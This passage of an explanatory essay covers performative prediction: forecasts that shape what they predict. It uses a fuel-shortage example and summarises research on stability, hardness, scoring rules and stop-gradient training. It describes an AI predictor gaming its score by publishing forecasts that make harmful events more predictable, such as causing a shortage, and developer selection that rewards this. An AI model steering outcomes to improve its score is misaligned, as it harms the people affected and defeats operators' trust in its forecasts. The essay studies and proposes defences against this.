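| 5% | 11% | +6 points |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 25% | 15% | −10 points |
| 50% | 20% | −30 points |
| 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| 95% | 95% | 0 |

There are three self-consistent forecasts: 12.5%, 80% and 95%.

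Suppose that in ordinary times the forecast stays between 5% and 25%. An analyst with enough data would correctly estimate that each additional point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the probability. If the analyst extended this line to 100%, they would find only one self-consistent forecast, 12.5%. More data from ordinary times would make the estimate more precise without revealing the other two self-consistent forecasts.

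Now suppose the reserve is larger and lasts until the forecast reaches 60%. The probability of a shortage is 22% at that point and rises by two points for each further point in the forecast, but it reaches its maximum of 95% only when the forecast is 96.5%. The probability therefore stays below the forecast from 60% upward, and 12.5% is the only self-consistent forecast. The two reserves give the same probabilities for all forecasts up to 50%, so the operator can't tell from records in that range whether there are one or three self-consistent forecasts, but could find out by asking how much fuel is in the reserve.

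A stabiliser can also run out without creating another self-consistent forecast. With the smaller reserve, the probability is 30 points below the forecast when the fuel runs out. It can equal the forecast again only if each further point in the forecast adds at least about 1.67 points to the probability. A convincing argument that drivers react less strongly than that would rule out the other two forecasts.

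Forecasts that prevent what they predict are common in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients are likely to be readmitted and give them extra care, which can prevent the readmission. If too many patients needed this care at once, the hospital might run out of staff, and high-risk forecasts would no longer prevent readmissions. The model's earlier record would not show when this would happen. Fybish and Susnjak contrast readmission models with models that predict death, where a high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the forecast come true.

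### How far the comparison with economies goes

The fuel reserve resembles a central bank's room to cut interest rates, though not in every respect. Both offset small disturbances but eventually run out, and behaviour in ordinary times does not show what happens after that.

In an economy, millions of people form their own expectations and none of them can choose the equilibrium, so economists ask how the economy could slide into a liquidity trap and whether people could learn to expect one. A single predictor that everyone believes can publish 12.5% one week and 95% the next, and be right both times. It could also publish 80%, which people would never reach by gradually correcting their forecasts. A single predictor is therefore more dangerous in this respect than a population's expectations, but it is also easier to test and restrict.

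The fuel forecast is a single number between 0% and 100%, so a proof can cover every possible answer. When a predictor forecasts a whole path, whether the forecast comes true can also depend on what people expect after the path ends. Suppose an AI system forecasts inflation for the next nine years in the standard example. It could publish 2% for every year, or the falling path that starts at 1.9% and reaches −0.56% in the ninth year. The first forecast comes true if people expect 2% inflation in the tenth year, and the second if they expect −1.84%. A proof that only one nine-year forecast is self-consistent therefore needs an assumption about the tenth year, like the end points that economists assume. The same problem can affect a system that forecasts one event at a time, if people's reaction to this week's forecast depends on what they expect next week's to be.

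The operator of a predictor can also limit which forecasts it gives, whereas a central bank cannot forbid people from expecting deflation. If the fuel system is allowed to publish only forecasts up to 50%, 12.5% is its only self-consistent forecast, regardless of how drivers would react to higher ones.

But the limit may rule out every accurate forecast. Suppose a refinery fire raises the probability of a shortage by 35 points at every forecast, up to the maximum of 95%. With the smaller reserve, the probability is then 55% when the forecast is 50%, and every permitted forecast is at least five points too low. Even a limit that looks harmless can matter. If the system could publish only multiples of 10%, then in ordinary times 80% would be the only permitted forecast that was exactly right.

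### When a trained model is the only stable one

Machine-learning researchers usually study models with many adjustable parameters, rather than a single published probability. A model is *performatively stable* if it is optimal for the data that its own deployment produces. Developers who retrain it on those data get the same model back.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced this framework, give a condition under which there is exactly one stable model. It uses three numbers. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The other two describe the loss, which measures the model's errors: β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss must curve upwards. If

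ε < γ/β,

then retraining any two models brings them closer together, to at most εβ/γ times their previous distance. By Banach's theorem, there is only one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The sensitivity must cover every pair of models that the developers could deploy, including pairs they never would. For a single probability scored by squared error, β equals γ, so the condition requires a sensitivity below 1. The fuel forecast appears to have a sensitivity of 0.2 in ordinary weeks, but its actual sensitivity is 2 because of what happens above 50%. An analyst who used 0.2 would wrongly conclude that 12.5% was the only stable forecast. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since with the larger reserve there is only one stable forecast even though the sensitivity is still 2.

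Under weaker assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists, but not that it is the only one. They also show that retraining can fail to reach a stable model even when it is the only one. In their example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times θ. The only stable value is 0. But if θ starts above 0, the outcome is positive and retraining sets θ to −1. The outcome is then negative and retraining sets θ to 1, so θ alternates between the two values forever, however small ε is. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, which makes γ zero.

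Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when the condition fails, finding a stable model is hard in general, whatever method developers use. They write ρ for εβ/γ, so the condition becomes ρ < 1. They prove that finding an approximately stable model just above this threshold is *PPAD-complete*, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. If the permitted error is 0.001 on their measure of stability, hard cases already exist at a ρ of about 1.07. Any method that learns about people's reactions only by retraining may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

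The problem remains hard even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. The difficulty comes from limits on the parameters, since without them one could solve the model as a system of linear equations. A floor on interest rates complicates otherwise linear economic models in a similar way.

These results concern the worst cases among models with many parameters. For a single event, we can still find a self-consistent forecast easily by checking a grid. The results also don't show how many stable models exist, since finding one is a separate task from ruling out others. Anagnostides and colleagues also find an efficient method for values of ρ very slightly above 1, so the problem does not suddenly become hard at the threshold.

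### Stable mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the hardness result by letting developers choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Developers can find such a mixture by running a *no-regret algorithm* and then choosing at random among the models from all rounds. The algorithm updates the model after each round so that the average loss over all rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

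The proof assumes nothing about how people respond to the models, not even that their responses are continuous. In practice, responses are often discontinuous because people act on a forecast only when it crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff for receiving additional help.

In one of their examples, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is 50% or lower and certain not to happen if it is higher, so no forecast is self-consistent. If the predictor is retrained on only the latest outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%. If it instead publishes the average of all past outcomes, starting from 0%, its forecasts are 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on, approaching 50%. The event happens about half the time, so no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on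 these outcomes than this mixture of forecasts.

But almost every forecast in the sequence is badly wrong when the predictor publishes it. The event always happens after a forecast of 50% and never after one of 57%. So a mixture of forecasts can be stable even if none of them is self-consistent.

Mixtures also make multiplicity worse. In the fuel example with the smaller reserve, suppose the agency publishes 12.5% in half of weeks, chosen at random, and 95% in the others. Each forecast is accurate in the weeks when people see it, and no single forecast would have a lower average loss over all weeks. The mixture is therefore stable, and so is a mixture of these two forecasts in any other proportion. This gives infinitely many stable mixtures, compared with three stable forecasts.

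Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on all previous models and to several predictors that affect one another's data. The second case matters if many AI systems forecast the same events. They report that earlier work by Narang and colleagues could guarantee convergence only if the squares of the predictors' ρ values summed to less than one. With 100 predictors that have the same ρ, that value would have to be below 0.1. The new result does not need this condition, but it shows only that stable mixtures exist and how to find them. Farina and Perdomo also warn that in the worst cases a stable solution can have the highest loss of all.

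### A predictor that does not publish the only self-consistent forecast

Suppose the operator has proved that only one forecast is self-consistent. Whether the predictor publishes it depends on how the operator rewards forecasts.

Forecasters are usually rewarded with a *proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the event. One such rule imposes a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If q is the true probability, the expected penalty is

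(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how uncertain the event is. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first term and does best by reporting q. But if the forecast affects q, the forecaster can also reduce its penalty by making the event more predictable.

In the fuel example with the larger reserve, 12.5% is the only self-consistent forecast, but two other forecasts have lower expected penalties.

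| Forecast | Probability of a shortage | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 96.5% | 95% | 0.0002 | 0.0475 | 0.048 |

A predictor that minimised its expected penalty would publish a forecast of 96.5%. That forecast would be wrong by only 1.5 percentage points, and it would make a shortage almost certain. The larger reserve removed the harmful self-consistent forecast, but the predictor would still have an incentive to cause a shortage.

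Requiring the predictor's influence to be weak everywhere would prevent this outcome, but it would not make the predictor honest. Suppose the reserve never runs out, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p for all forecasts. The best forecast under this rule is 0%, although the true probability is then 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that something similar can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which only the honest forecast is best when forecasts have no influence. For any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a forecast map with a slope below one everywhere that makes it the only self-consistent forecast. Even so, another forecast has a better expected score under that map.

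They also show that this is the normal case. If we draw a smooth forecast map at random, under mild conditions on the distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. This is because the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the error, so a small error adds very little to it and can reduce the penalty for uncertainty by more. If the fuel predictor lowers its forecast from 12.5% to 11.5%, the probability of a shortage falls to 12.3%. This adds about 0.00006 to the penalty for inaccuracy but takes 0.0015 off the penalty for uncertainty.

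For the quadratic rule, the error in a forecast of a single event is at most half the largest slope of the forecast map. In the example above, this limit is 10 points, and the forecast of 0% reaches it. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using randomly chosen linear maps. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences.

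If there are only two outcomes and the operator knows a limit on the slope of the forecast map, a different scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to the resulting probability. But the rule must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule. To keep errors below one percentage point with a slope of at most 0.2, it has to penalize a small error about 28 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. If the slope can be 2, as in the fuel example, the ratio is about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this guarantee has a similar problem, and that with three outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

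Even with two outcomes, such a rule does not make a predictor indifferent between several self-consistent forecasts, because either the highest or the lowest scores best. An operator who knew which outcome was harmful might choose a rule that favours the lowest forecast of that outcome, but the predictor would then be steering events on the operator's behalf.

Dividing the task among many forecasters also reduces the incentive to mislead. Treutlein and Hudson study a simple prediction market whose forecast averages the traders' forecasts, weighted by capital. A trader with little capital can hardly affect the outcome, so its score depends almost entirely on accuracy. With 100 equal traders, a slope of 2 and the quadratic rule, each trader's equilibrium forecast is within one percentage point of the true probability. But in the fuel example with the smaller reserve, the market could still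 settle near either 12.5% or 95%. The result also assumes that each trader takes the others' forecasts as given, which may be wrong if many traders are copies of one AI model.

### Training a predictor to ignore its influence

Treutlein and Hudson also consider changing how the predictor improves its forecasts. A training algorithm typically calculates the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in the model would affect its score, and then adjusts the model to improve the score. With a *stop-gradient*, the calculation leaves out the forecast's effect on the event. For the quadratic rule, each adjustment then moves the forecast part of the way towards the resulting probability, as in adaptive learning. The forecast stops changing exactly when it equals that probability, which makes it self-consistent. This training gives the predictor no incentive to change its forecast to make the event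 more predictable, and it does not compare self-consistent forecasts with one another.

When there are several self-consistent forecasts, the predictor's starting point determines which one it reaches. With the smaller fuel reserve and small steps, every start below 80% leads to 12.5%, and every start above 80% leads to 95%. Treutlein and Hudson prove this kind of convergence only for starts near a self-consistent forecast where the slope of the forecast map is below one. The same condition is the test for learnability.

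With the larger reserve, the forecast converges to 12.5% from every starting point, because the probability of a shortage is higher than any forecast below 12.5% and lower than any forecast above it. For this kind of predictor, a proof of global uniqueness supports the operator's conclusion that the system cannot choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. The proof must cover all forecasts, because otherwise an unusual starting point could lead to a different one.

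It is also hard to ensure that a predictor ignores its influence. Treutlein and Hudson point out that developers may reintroduce the incentive when they compare training methods and keep the one with the best total score, since exploiting the influence improves the score.

Choosing the best of several trained models can have a similar effect. Suppose developers train ten versions of the fuel predictor with the smaller reserve, from random starting points between 0% and 100%. They test each version by publishing its forecasts and keep the one with the lowest average penalty. The chance that at least one version starts above 80% is about 89%. A version that starts there ends at 95%, with an expected penalty of 0.0475 instead of 0.109, so the developers will probably keep it. The selection therefore favours a shortage even though no single training run does.

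Training on historical data avoids this problem, because a model cannot change what has already happened. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained this way might learn to forecast what it believes without learning to influence events. But they caution that even if training rewards the right behaviour, a model may pursue a different objective when it makes new predictions. In their view, the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence.
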